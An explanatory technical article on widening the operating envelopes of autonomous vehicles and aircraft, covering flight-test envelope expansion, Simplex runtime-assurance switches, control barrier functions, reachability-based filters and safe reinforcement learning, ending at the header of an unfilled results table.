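# Runtime assurance and safe learning for gradually widening where autonomous systems may operate

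## What an operating envelope is and why it starts narrow

Before an autonomous system such as a driverless car, a pilotless aircraft or a delivery robot begins work, its developer and its regulator settle on an operating envelope, which is the whole set of states, outside conditions and scale of use within which the system may run. The first envelope rarely covers everywhere the system might one day be useful. A driverless taxi service might start with twenty cars on a few dozen mapped streets, by day, below 50 km/h. If that goes well, the developer asks to add faster roads, driving in rain or a second city. Each approved enlargement is called a widening step.

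Two families of engineering methods address how to take such steps safely. Runtime assurance checks the system while it operates and replaces or changes its commands when they would break a safety rule. Safe learning uses data from operation to improve the system, or the engineers' knowledge of it, while following the safety rules during learning. Both deal with a problem that is older than autonomous machines and appears in a fairly simple form in flight testing.

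### Envelope expansion in flight testing

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and load factors at which it can fly (load factor is the ratio of lift to weight, which rises in a hard turn). During a test programme, the term covers only the part of that range that crews have already flown successfully, even if the aircraft was designed for more. Extending that part point by point is called envelope expansion.

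The X-59, a piloted NASA research jet designed to soften the sonic boom to a thump, is a current example. After its first flight in October 2025, mechanics removed the engine, the seat and more than 70 panels for inspection. Because this maintenance might have altered the aircraft, the team wanted to confirm the earlier result before relying on it. For the second flight, in March 2026, NASA planned to repeat a condition from the first flight, about 230 mph at 12,000 feet, and run checks there before moving on to 260 mph at 20,000 feet (NASA, 2026). The team planned to work up to the design target, Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet, in what test pilot Jim Less called "small, measured chunks".

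Before the X-59's first supersonic flight, NASA (2026) reported that the jet had reached Mach 0.95 and 43,000 feet by late May, while strain gauges recorded the forces on its structure. By then the team had also returned to lower and slower test points, because an envelope has lower limits too. By late October the jet had made 41 flights and reached a top speed of Mach 1.53, according to AVweb's *NASA Takes Ownership of X-59 Supersonic Aircraft* (2026), and the expansion was still under way.

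Clearing the next test point requires both an uneventful flight and data that match the predictions. NASA's (2026) account of the first 25 flights describes a "real-time digital twin", a simulation that engineers compare with the flight data as they arrive. The two have agreed closely on controllability, structural loads and the stability margin, meaning how near the aircraft comes to instability. Between flights, staff review the data and make refinements, including small changes to the control software. The case for going faster therefore rests on predictions, made from computer models and wind tunnels, that have been accurate at every point flown so far. Loads well above the prediction would be a reason to stop, even if nothing broke.

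Even when the physics is well understood, an aircraft can behave unexpectedly at the next test point. Flutter is an unstable oscillation in which airflow, the springiness of the structure and its inertia reinforce one another, often until something breaks. In 1935, the German engineer Von Schlippe ran the first formal flutter test. He shook aircraft at progressively higher speeds and plotted the size of the response, expecting it to rise steeply near the dangerous speed. The method worked on several types until a Junkers JU90 fluttered and crashed during tests in 1938. *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (Kehoe, 1995) describes how engineers later measured damping, the rate at which vibrations die away, at each speed and extrapolated the trend to judge whether the aircraft would be stable at the next. Kehoe warns that such trends do not extrapolate accurately, and that an aircraft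 can go from stable to unstable within a few knots.

Two of Kehoe's cases are relevant beyond flutter. In a 1950s test, small rockets set off flutter 5 knots below a speed at which sharp rudder movements had earlier caused no trouble. The rudder movements had been too weak a test. In 1986, a Transavia PL12/T-400 passed its initial flutter flights, which relied on control movements and ordinary turbulence, but its rudder and tail boom shook violently on a later flight in rough weather. The initial flights had cleared the aircraft only for mild air, and nobody had recorded that limit.

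Engineers have tried to improve on damping trends, which a Tech Briefs article calls "traditional, but unreliable". The article describes the flutterometer, a tool that predicts where instability lies from the current test point, so that the crew can judge how large the next increase may safely be.

### The operational design domain, and three ways to widen

Most of the difficulty for a driverless car comes from its surroundings, so developers define much of its envelope as an operational design domain (ODD). This is the set of outside conditions in which the system may operate, such as road types, geographic area, weather, time of day and traffic. Standards bodies define an ODD as the conditions the system was specifically designed for. It therefore reflects the designers' intent, whereas a flight-test envelope records what crews have demonstrated. Defining an ODD doesn't show that the system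 can handle those conditions, which requires separate evidence. The boundary of an ODD is also a little blurred in practice, because some regulators' lists include a speed range, which describes the vehicle's own state as much as its surroundings.

An envelope can grow to include more physical states, more outside conditions or more exposure. Each kind of growth needs different evidence, and it is easy to present evidence for one as though it covered another.

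The X-59's move from 230 to 260 mph adds physical states to its envelope. Engineers can measure speed and load, raise them gradually, and use a physical model to relate each value to the next. Good evidence for such a step includes measurements close to the old boundary, a prediction for the new point, and a margin for error. A handful of well-instrumented flights can provide strong evidence, although flutter can begin abruptly after a small increase in speed.

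Suppose instead that a taxi service with permission to drive in dry daylight wants to add rain at night. These conditions differ in more than one variable. Wet asphalt reflects headlights, water on a lens blurs the image, pedestrians hurry and carry umbrellas, and these effects combine. Even a large number of dry daylight miles provides little evidence about any of them. The developer needs to list what differs and test those differences. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of a proposed United Nations regulation on automated driving systems, lists a combination of virtual, track and real-world testing as required.

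Exposure is the easiest of the three to overlook, because it can grow while the vehicle and the streets stay the same. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* (The Korea Herald, 2026) reports that robotaxi fleets in China and the United States more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles, and that the International Energy Agency forecasts between 700,000 and three million worldwide by 2035. A hypothetical fault that causes a crash once in ten million hours of driving would cause one about every 27 years in a fleet of 100 cars that each drive ten hours a day, and about every four months in a fleet of 8,000. The risk per ride is the same, but a risk that is tolerable in a pilot project may not be tolerable in a national service. The evidence needed for this kind of expansion is a statistical bound on the rate of rare events, based on a large amount of operation under representative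 conditions. An hourly rate does not capture the risk that cars running the same software version can all fail together.

Real proposals often combine the three. Expanding to a second city adds both streets and cars, and allowing motorway driving adds higher speeds and a new kind of traffic.

### What approval requires, and why learned components strain it

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, define three terms used in deciding whether a system may operate. Verification determines whether a system meets its requirements. Validation assesses whether it meets its users' needs, and therefore whether the requirements themselves are right. A car that is required to stop within 30 metres, and does, passes verification. If children on its streets regularly step out 20 metres ahead, validation should reveal that the requirement is wrong. In certification,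 an assessor checks the system against the standards that apply to every system of its kind, such as those for passenger aircraft.

The fourth term, the safety case, is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that, under the draft UN rules, the manufacturer uses the safety case to show that it has defined its safety objectives, found and mitigated the hazards, and validated the system for its intended scope. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A report of the forum's March session on GlobalAutoRegs explains that the rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety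 management system (its internal processes for handling safety) and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The stated environment therefore matters a good deal, because changing the ODD changes the claim that the safety case must support.

Conventional software suits this kind of scrutiny. For example, if a car must brake when the gap ahead falls below its stopping distance, an engineer can find the lines of code that compute the gap, compare it with the stopping distance and command the brakes. The engineer can then trace each line to the written requirement and test every branch.

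Nobody has written a complete set of rules for recognising pedestrians, so developers train a neural network on examples. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the network's outputs fit the examples. The program that runs the network may be short and easy to check, but the network's behaviour depends on the weights, and no weight corresponds to a rule such as "a person in a wheelchair counts as a pedestrian". A reviewer could read every weight and still not know how the network will respond to a new image. Tests help, but they can cover only some of the possible images. Retraining the network to fix one error can also change its outputs for other images, so a review of the old version only partly applies to the new one.

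Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have verified some properties of some neural networks, but judge that the complexity and changing nature of learned controllers often rule out rigorous guarantees. Their alternative is runtime assurance, which leaves the learned controller unproven and puts a simpler, verified mechanism between it and the machine. They add that this should raise confidence in a system but cannot replace some initial confidence in the controller. Runtime assurance also works only for rules that can be stated in terms of quantities the machine can measure. If the safeguard relies on the same camera as the controller, neither will detect a pedestrian the camera fails to capture.

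### The circular problem and the proposed loop

Before approving a car for snow, a regulator wants evidence that it is safe in snow. The most direct evidence would be a long record of driving in snow, but the car cannot build that record without permission to drive there. The same problem arises when extending any autonomous system to new conditions.

Developers can partly get around this problem by simulating snow, driving on a closed track or putting a trained person behind the wheel. Each substitute may differ from real operation in its own way, though, and checking a snow simulator requires data from real snow. Flight testers face a similar difficulty. According to Kehoe, a crew must still fly close to the flutter speed before it can detect the approaching instability. But testers can use aerodynamics to make useful predictions about speeds nobody has yet flown, while no comparable theory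 predicts what drivers and pedestrians will do in an unfamiliar city.

The problem is worse for rare failures. Hobbs and colleagues note that in commercial aviation, a failure counts as "extremely improbable" if it happens about once in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft flying nonstop would take about 114,000 years to log that many hours.

The proposed answer is to deploy the system in a narrow envelope, monitor it, learn from the results, argue for widening the envelope, widen it, and repeat the process from there. Each step produces an input for the next.

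A narrow first deployment must be safe enough to justify without an operating record, and it must give the developer experience that is useful for the next expansion. These aims conflict. A shuttle that circles a fenced car park at walking pace is very safe, but its developer learns almost nothing about driving in a city. The starting envelope therefore has to be narrow in the respects that create danger and realistic in the others.

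Developers need to monitor more than crashes, because a sound system in an easy domain will have few or none. Hard braking, safeguard interventions and near misses are also informative, but developers need to know the hours driven in each condition to turn these events into rates. According to Sidley, the draft UN rules require manufacturers to have processes for monitoring operations, investigating and reporting safety-relevant occurrences, and using the lessons to update their hazard analysis.

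Learning can mean that the engineers correct their model of the system, or that the system itself changes. When the system changes, its existing operating record comes from the previous version. Repeating an old test point after maintenance, as the X-59 team does, is an easy remedy for a machine with a few critical quantities. For a retrained network, it is much less clear which old points to repeat, or how many.

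The argument must then include a reason why experience from the old domain counts in the new one, along with each difference between the two and the evidence that covers it. This is probably the weakest part of the argument. The Transavia's test record was accurate, but the problem was the unstated assumption that the air on later flights would be like the air during the tests.

Each widening of the envelope should be small enough that a mistake in the argument for it shows up before it does much harm, and the operator must be able to return to the previous envelope. An operator can easily raise speed in increments or open a city one district at a time. Other steps are all or nothing, such as removing the human safety driver from a car.

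## The monitor, the backup controller and the switch between them

Simplex, one of the most widely used forms of runtime assurance, uses software to take over from an autonomous system's controller when the system is about to do something dangerous. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) compare it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, where the student may drive for as long as the instructor can still step in.

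Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s. An early publication is *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* by Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995). According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* by Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), the original purpose was to test new and complex controllers safely on safety-critical systems and to update controllers while the system kept running. Crenshaw's dissertation (2008), which Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

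In each control cycle, the primary controller proposes a command and the monitor predicts where that command would lead. The switch then either passes the command on or rejects it and hands control to the backup controller.

### A braking example

Consider a car that can see 40 m ahead and may come across a stationary obstacle at that distance. It takes 0.5 s to react, and in that time it covers 0.5v metres at speed v. It then brakes at a guaranteed rate a, which takes another v²/(2a) metres. The backup controller simply brakes fully. To stop for anything that comes into view, the car must satisfy

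0.5v + v²/(2a) ≤ 40.

If a is 3 m/s², the highest permissible speed is about 14.1 m/s, or 51 km/h.

Suppose the car is doing 12 m/s when an obstacle appears 40 m ahead. It would need 30 m to stop, 6 m for reaction and 24 m for braking. The primary controller issues a command to hold speed, perhaps to steer around the obstacle. The software runs ten cycles a second, so the monitor predicts that the car will be 1.2 m closer after the next cycle, at 38.8 m. That is more than 30 m, so the switch lets the command through. After eight cycles the gap is 30.4 m. The ninth command would reduce it to 29.2 m, less than the car needs to stop, so the switch rejects the command and the backup controller brakes, stopping the car 0.4 m from the obstacle.

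The inequality sets the speed limit from the sensor range, the reaction time and the braking rate that engineers can guarantee, so the limit is the same however well or badly the primary controller drives. The brakes might achieve 6 m/s² on most days, but the switch can use only the guaranteed rate. If further tests supported a guarantee of 4 m/s², the limit would rise to 16 m/s without any change to the car.

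Hobbs and colleagues point out that the safety proof gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when they change that controller. This is the main attraction of Simplex for learned controllers, because engineers can retrain the primary network without revisiting the proof, although they do have to revisit it if they change the backup.

Musau and colleagues note that a switch that always selected the backup controller would be safe but useless. The difficulty is leaving the primary controller in charge for as long as possible while still switching in time to keep the system safe.

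### Which states count as safe

Engineers write each safety rule as a function φᵢ of the system's state x that is zero or positive when the system obeys the rule. The constraint set C contains the states that break no rule at this moment:

C = {x : φᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every i}.

For the car, the state is the gap d to the obstacle and the speed v, and the only rule is d ≥ 0. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 mph. It hasn't hit anything, so it is in the constraint set, but braking at 3 m/s² it would need about 333 m to stop.

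The safe set leaves out such hopeless states. It contains the states in C from which some available control can keep the system in C for all time. Without the reaction delay, the car's safe set is

S = {(d, v) : d ≥ v²/(2a)}.

Proving that a set S is safe means proving that it is forward invariant, so that a system that starts in S never leaves it. If x(0) is in S, then x(t) is in S for all t ≥ 0. Forward invariance depends on the controller as well as the set. Full braking makes the car's safe set forward invariant, because each metre of braking reduces both d and v²/(2a) by one metre, so the margin d − v²/(2a) stays constant until the car stops. Under gentler braking the margin shrinks, and the car may leave the set.

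The largest part of C that any available control law can make forward invariant is the viability kernel:

K = {x in C : some available control keeps x(t) in C for all t ≥ 0}.

Engineers can write down the safe set for a car approaching a wall, but they can rarely compute all of it for a machine with many state variables. Instead, they use a smaller forward invariant set that they can prove lies inside it, and the switch treats every state outside this smaller set as dangerous. As a result, the primary controller cannot use some states from which the system could recover.

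### Calculating beforehand or simulating on the spot

Engineers can work out the proven part of the safe set before deployment. In this explicit method, they look for a function h that is zero or positive throughout that part. At run time, the monitor predicts the next state and evaluates h there, and the switch rejects the command if the result is negative.

Most of the verification then happens in advance. The engineers must show that the set lies inside the constraint set and that the backup controller keeps it forward invariant. For a smooth system, they can prove invariance by checking only that the backup does not let h decrease on the boundary, where h = 0. They also need an accurate prediction, but only for one cycle ahead.

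Nesti and colleagues used this method for a pendulum that balances upright on the end of a rotating arm. Its state consists of two angles and their rates of change. They fitted an ellipsoid, written xᵀPx < 1, inside the region from which a simple backup controller can rebalance the pendulum. They then sampled the ellipsoid's boundary in simulation, varying the model's parameters by 5%, and the backup recovered the pendulum from every sampled state. As they acknowledge, sampling can't give an absolute guarantee. For systems with many more variables, even finding a suitable set can become intractable, or the set may be so small that the primary controller can hardly operate.

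The implicit method avoids computing a large set. In every cycle, the monitor simulates what the backup controller would do from the predicted next state. If x_b(t) is the simulated path and B is a small set already known to be forward invariant, the switch accepts the command only when

x_b(t) is in C for 0 ≤ t ≤ T, and x_b(T) is in B.

The condition at the end is necessary because a simulation lasting T seconds provides no evidence about what happens afterwards. For a car, B might be standing still in a safe place. An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest circling. For a spacecraft, they suggest a set of safe orbits.

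Engineers must still prove that B is forward invariant, but safety now depends mostly on the model. The model has to be accurate for the whole recovery, and small errors can grow as the simulation gets longer. The computer has to finish each simulation before the decision is due. It checks the path only at separate points in time, so it could miss a violation between them unless engineers add a margin. But the method is easier to adapt. If the car becomes heavier, for example, engineers can update the simulation instead of recomputing the whole set.

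Many designs combine the methods. A larger set B, proven in advance, shortens the simulation needed at run time.

A single simulated path is also accurate only if the monitor has exact values for the starting state and the forces on the vehicle. Musau and colleagues instead computed a region containing all the states that a one-tenth-scale racing car could reach, given limited uncertainty. Their system switched to the backup controller if this region touched an obstacle or the corresponding region for an opposing car. They assumed that the opponent would keep its speed and direction for a short time, so the guarantee doesn't cover swerving, which is fairly common in a race.

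### Black-Box Simplex

The classic design requires a proven backup controller, which may be hard to build for a group of aircraft or robots. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) remove this requirement in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (cyber-physical systems, or computer-controlled machines). Their backup controller can be a neural network that sometimes produces bad plans, because the system checks each plan before relying on it.

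In each cycle, the primary controller proposes one command. The backup controller extends it into a complete plan, such as "do this now, then turn left, then fly straight". A decision module, which combines the monitor and the switch, simulates the plan. It accepts the plan only if the system would stay safe throughout and could repeat the last command forever without breaking a rule. If the plan is accepted, the system executes the first command and stores the rest. If the next plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the system follows the stored commands.

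The safety proof works by induction. The system starts with a safe plan, and the decision module replaces it only with another safe plan, so a safe plan is always available, whatever the two controllers do. Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the primary controller keeps control throughout if its commands are always recoverable. This second result requires that the backup always finds a safe plan when one exists and that the decision module always recognises it. A poor backup therefore reduces performance but not safety, which depends on the decision module being correct.

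Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16 fighters that start around a circle and fly towards its centre. The primary controller sends each aircraft straight across. The backup uses neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks handle two aircraft at a time, so the researchers applied them to every pair.

With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass within 175 feet of each other, well inside the 500 feet that counts as a near mid-air collision. Black-Box Simplex, set to require 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but Black-Box Simplex diverted the aircraft much less from their routes. It kept them 1,600 feet apart, compared with 5,342 feet for the networks alone. With fifteen, the networks alone failed again, while Black-Box Simplex kept the aircraft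 at least 1,500.5 feet apart. Without being programmed to, the aircraft began circling roughly like traffic in a roundabout.

Half a foot is a comfortable margin only when the aircraft behave exactly as the model predicts. A gust of wind could use it up, so a real system would need a larger buffer. The simulation may also be too slow. It ran about 55 times faster than real time per aircraft on a laptop, and the system made a decision every two seconds. One processor simulating fifteen aircraft in turn could cover only about seven seconds of flight for each between decisions, and a plan may well have to be longer than that. The stored plan would keep the aircraft safe in the meantime, but it would take over from the primary controller more often.

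### When the primary controller may return

Once the backup controller has taken over, the switch needs a rule for ending the intervention. The simplest is to return control as soon as the primary controller's next command would be safe. In the braking example, a moment of braking lowers the speed and the stopping distance. The switch might then return control, the primary controller would accelerate, and the switch would intervene again. This rapid alternation, known as chattering, wears out actuators and makes the ride unpleasant.

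A common remedy for repeated switching is to set a stricter threshold for leaving the backup controller than for switching to it. Nesti and colleagues switch the pendulum to its backup when the value of xᵀPx reaches 1, but switch back only once it has fallen below 0.1. The gap between the thresholds, called hysteresis, keeps a small disturbance from switching the controllers back and forth. However, it also keeps the backup controller in charge for longer than safety requires.

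Other systems latch, keeping the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as a fixed time passing, the system reaching a particular position or a person giving permission. In a second experiment by Nesti and colleagues, a small rover that had made a safety stop could not resume until a human operator acknowledged it. That seems sensible when the stop may indicate a fault, but a fleet that makes thousands of stops a day would need many operators.

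Switching back quickly can also work. Mehmood and colleagues sent twelve simulated robots across a circle, and the decision module accepted each new safe plan as soon as it arrived. The module fell back on the stored plan ten times. All twelve robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, where the required minimum was 1.7.

Switching too late is more dangerous than switching too often. Suppose the monitor in the braking example checked the current gap instead of the predicted one. At 30.4 m it would not switch, because the car needs only 30 m to stop. One cycle later the gap would be 29.2 m, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 2 m/s even if it braked. Nesti and colleagues left out this prediction for the pendulum because computing time was short and their ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable region. The omission caused no failure in their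 tests, but they advise designers to account for the risk.

Large systems may contain several switches, and these can interfere with one another. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the example of a battery-powered rover. When its charge runs low, the mission-planning backup sends it back to the last charging station. This relies on the return trip using no more energy than the outward one. Only the navigation backup guarantees that, so both components must switch together. If just one did, the rover could run out of power on the way even if each component worked as designed.

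### Auto GCAS, a switch in service

US Air Force F-16s have carried a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since 2014. Its primary controller is a human pilot.

On 5 May 2016 (Air & Space Forces Magazine), a student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft went into a dive and dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. According to Hobbs and colleagues, his instructor, watching from another aircraft, called on him three times to recover. At the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

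Auto GCAS uses the implicit method. It continually predicts the path of its one recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull, and compares that path with the terrain. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* explains that the system relies on GPS and a digital terrain database, and acts at the last instant.

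In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers decided that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained before a recovery would scrape the ground. An alert pilot would already have acted by then, so the intervention would not be a nuisance.

This mattered because pilots could turn the system off. One told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots do so. The designers ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third, because the system could prevent collisions only if pilots left it on.

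The development programme flew 103 test flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failure, according to Air Combat Command, and by 2016 more than 600 F-16s had the software. In an undated summary, Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The same summary estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 fatalities in which a working aircraft hits the ground. The number of rescues can't confirm that estimate because it leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent.

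Still, this is strong evidence that switching can work outside the laboratory, although the conditions were favourable. Terrain doesn't move, and surveyors can map it in advance. The backup is the same every time, and pilots already knew it from their training. A car in traffic lacks these advantages, except perhaps a simple backup.

### What switching costs

Nesti and colleagues measured the computing overhead in 2025. They ran the neural network and the safety software on the same chip but in isolated virtual machines, so that a crash or cyberattack affecting the network would not reach the switch.

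The pendulum's control cycle lasted 4,000 microseconds. Computing the stability measure took at most 0.4 microseconds, and the switching logic took about 3. Nearly all the delay came from waiting for the neural network. Sending it the state and getting a command back took between 289 and 3,976 microseconds, which left only 24 microseconds in the worst case. The monitor also checks that the network's output is fresh, so a late command can trigger the backup controller, just as a dangerous state can.

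The rover had a longer cycle of 100 milliseconds, set by its lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. More than 99% of test messages between the two virtual machines took 10 microseconds or less for the round trip. When the experimenters threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the rover triggered a stop within one cycle. At its top speed of about 3 m/s, it would travel 0.3 m in one cycle, before the brakes began to act. The safety software also took up two processor cores, which the network then could not use.

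Runtime assurance also reduces performance. The rover's monitor defined three zones around the rover, with speed limits of 1.5 m/s and 1 m/s in the outer two and a compulsory stop in the innermost. The network normally drove at no more than 1 m/s, so the outer zones had no effect. To imitate a cyberattack, the experimenters doubled the network's output. The zones then slowed the rover in corners and wherever it weaved too close to a wall, but it finished the course without stopping.

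The experimenters made the side zones small because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many unnecessary stops. They considered the smaller zones sufficient because the network could not command more than 1 m/s. This made the protection at the sides depend partly on the primary controller, a dependence that Simplex is supposed to avoid. The imitation attack removed the speed limit, and one successful run at the higher speed is weak evidence that the side zones were large enough.

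### Where the design breaks

Sometimes there is no safe backup. Stopping may be adequate on a quiet street, but a car that stops in a motorway lane can be hit from behind. Its designers need another destination, such as the hard shoulder, and must show that the car can always reach it. Even Auto GCAS only warns the pilot if the aircraft is flying too slowly for the recovery manoeuvre. Widening where a system may operate can therefore remove the backup that the previous approval relied on, even if the primary controller handles the new conditions well.

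The switch also depends on a correct estimate of the current state. Suppose the car in the braking example is travelling at its limit of 14.1 m/s and its sensors report an obstacle at 40 m when the true distance is 35 m. The backup brakes at once, as designed, but the car still hits the obstacle at about 20 km/h. Hobbs and colleagues warn that without protection against a fault in the F-16's inertial navigation system, which tracks the aircraft's motion and orientation, Auto GCAS might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore checks its inputs and does not start a recovery if a subsystem it needs has failed.

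Such checks are harder to design when the state includes everything on a street. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose Simplex as the runtime safeguard for machines that use foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data. They caution that if the machine's description of the scene leaves out a pedestrian, its reasoning may be formally correct but wrong about what is there. A better backup or a faster switch would not correct that omission.

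Finally, the model may leave out a disturbance. Suppose rain reduces the car's braking from 3 to 2 m/s². At 14.1 m/s it needs about 56 m to stop, so it reaches an obstacle 40 m away still travelling at 29 km/h. This happens even though the sensors worked and the switch acted on time, because every calculation used the wrong value of a.

Engineers can guard against this by designing the check for the worst disturbance they expect. Mehmood and colleagues did so for seven robots with simple dynamics, and the check still took only about 2 milliseconds. For large groups of aircraft with complicated dynamics, current methods of computing every reachable state are unlikely to be fast enough. Allowing for the worst case also restricts operation. If the braking rate might be as low as 2 m/s², the car's speed limit falls to 11.7 m/s, or 42 km/h. The car has to observe that limit on dry days too, unless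 it can reliably tell a wet road from a dry one.

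## Filters that correct commands, and learning behind them

A Simplex switch can only accept the primary controller's command or discard it. If a car asks to hold its speed when it ought to slow down a little, the switch waits until the last safe moment and then brakes hard. A safety filter can instead change the command by the smallest amount that keeps the car safe. If u_des is the command the primary controller wants, the filter carries out the command u that solves

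minimise ‖u − u_des‖² subject to u keeping the state in the safe set.

When u_des is already safe, the filter leaves it unchanged. Hobbs and colleagues use the term active set invariance filter for designs that make small, smooth corrections. Such a filter must test whether a command keeps the state in the safe set, and the test must be quick enough to run in every control cycle.

### Control barrier functions

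A control barrier function provides such a test. It is a function h of the kind the explicit method uses, zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. The filter accepts only commands for which

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. Well inside the safe set, h is large and may fall quickly. At the boundary, where h = 0, it may not fall at all. Any system that obeys the condition has h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), so h never becomes negative. A simpler rule would be dh/dt ≥ 0, but Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is too restrictive. For a car approaching an obstacle, it would require full braking at any distance.

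The motion of many machines has the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where f describes what the machine does with no command and g describes the effect of the command. The filter's problem is then

minimise ½‖u − u_des‖² subject to ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u ≥ −αh(x).

This is a quadratic program because the quantity to minimise is quadratic in u and the constraint is linear. Computers can solve such problems in real time.

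The car from the previous section shows how it works. Leaving out the reaction time, let h = d − v²/(2a), with d, v and a as before. The command u is the acceleration, so braking is negative. The gap shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate u, which gives dh/dt = −v − vu/a. Putting this into the condition and rearranging gives

u ≤ a(αh/v − 1).

Suppose the car is 40 m from the obstacle at 12 m/s, with a = 3 m/s² and α = 0.5 per second. Then h = 40 − 24 = 16 m, and the limit is 3 × (0.5 × 16/12 − 1) = −1 m/s². If the primary controller commands constant speed, the filter brakes at 1 m/s² instead. If it commands braking at 2 m/s², the filter doesn't change the command. If the controller keeps commanding constant speed, the braking builds to about 2.3 m/s² and then eases as the car slowly approaches the obstacle. A switch using the same safe set would let the car continue at 12 m/s until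 it was 24 m away, then brake at the full 3 m/s².

The choice of α determines how early the filter acts. With α = 1, the limit in the same position is +1 m/s², so the car could still speed up a little. With α = 0.25, the car would already have to brake at 2 m/s². All three values keep the car safe in the model, but a low α makes the filter interfere more when the car is in no immediate danger.

The car can always satisfy this condition because full braking keeps h constant. This is true only because h accounts for the stopping distance. If the designer had used h = d, its rate of change would be −v regardless of braking, and the condition would not limit u. Guerrier and colleagues say the method's main weaknesses include the difficulty of finding a suitable h and the need for a model of the machine and its surroundings.

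### Predictive filters and Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

A predictive safety filter extends the implicit method of the previous section by choosing among many escape routes instead of simulating one fixed backup. It doesn't need a barrier function. In each cycle it searches for a plan, a sequence of commands u₀, u₁, …, u_N, that passes the same test as the backup's path and whose first command is as close as possible to u_des. For example, it might find that the car can steer around the obstacle. The filter needs an equally accurate model, and the optimisation in each cycle is larger because it chooses a whole sequence of commands.

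Hamilton-Jacobi reachability puts most of the work before deployment. For every state, engineers compute the best safety margin that any control could maintain:

V(x) = max over controls of [min over t ≥ 0 of φ(x(t))],

where φ is the safety rule's margin, such as the gap to the obstacle. The safe set is exactly the set of states where V ≥ 0. For the car, the best control is full braking and the smallest gap it reaches is d − v²/(2a), so V is the same function as h above.

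V can be worked out by hand for only a few machines. The standard numerical method stores V at every point of a grid. With 100 points per variable, the car's two variables need 10,000 values, while a machine with six variables needs a trillion. Once V has been computed, using it at run time takes little computation. He, Shi and colleagues (2025) consider an accurate solution nearly impossible for general nonlinear systems in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*. Researchers now approximate V with neural networks for tasks such as robot walking and high-speed racing, as Oh, Nguyen and colleagues note in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025). But an approximation may put the boundary in the wrong place, so the guarantee no longer follows automatically.

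He and colleagues go further and learn a function of both state and command, so the filter can judge a command without using a model to predict the next state at run time. Their trial-and-error version has no formal guarantee because the learning error could be any size. They can restore a guarantee if the error has a known bound and the engineers start with a controller known to be safe, but these conditions are often hard to meet.

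### Which action the policy learns from

In reinforcement learning, a controller, called a policy, tries actions and adjusts itself to increase a numerical reward. Trying actions on a real machine is dangerous, so developers may put a filter between the policy and the machine during training, a practice often called shielding. Some shields remove unsafe actions before the policy chooses, while others correct its choice afterwards.

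When a filter corrects a command, the developer must decide what to record for training. Suppose the policy commands the car to hold speed, the filter makes it brake at 1 m/s² instead, and the trip continues safely and earns a good reward. If the developer records that reward against the command to hold speed, the policy learns that holding speed works well there, which is true only while the filter is present. Recording the braking command matches what the car did, but doesn't show that the policy's own command was wrong. The developer can also record the policy's command and subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes.

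Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) compared these options in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* by training 880 agents, ten for each of 88 set-ups. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. To dock, the craft had to come within 20 m of another at no more than 0.2 m/s, while obeying a speed limit that fell as it got closer. The researchers used Simplex switches and barrier filters, each in explicit and implicit form. They trained the agents with either PPO, which learns from what its current policy has just done, or SAC, which also reuses older experience. They tested each trained agent 100 times with the filter on and off.

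The results below are for two-dimensional docking with PPO and an explicit Simplex switch. The last two columns count time steps per run.

| Training method | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Interventions, filter on | Violations, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
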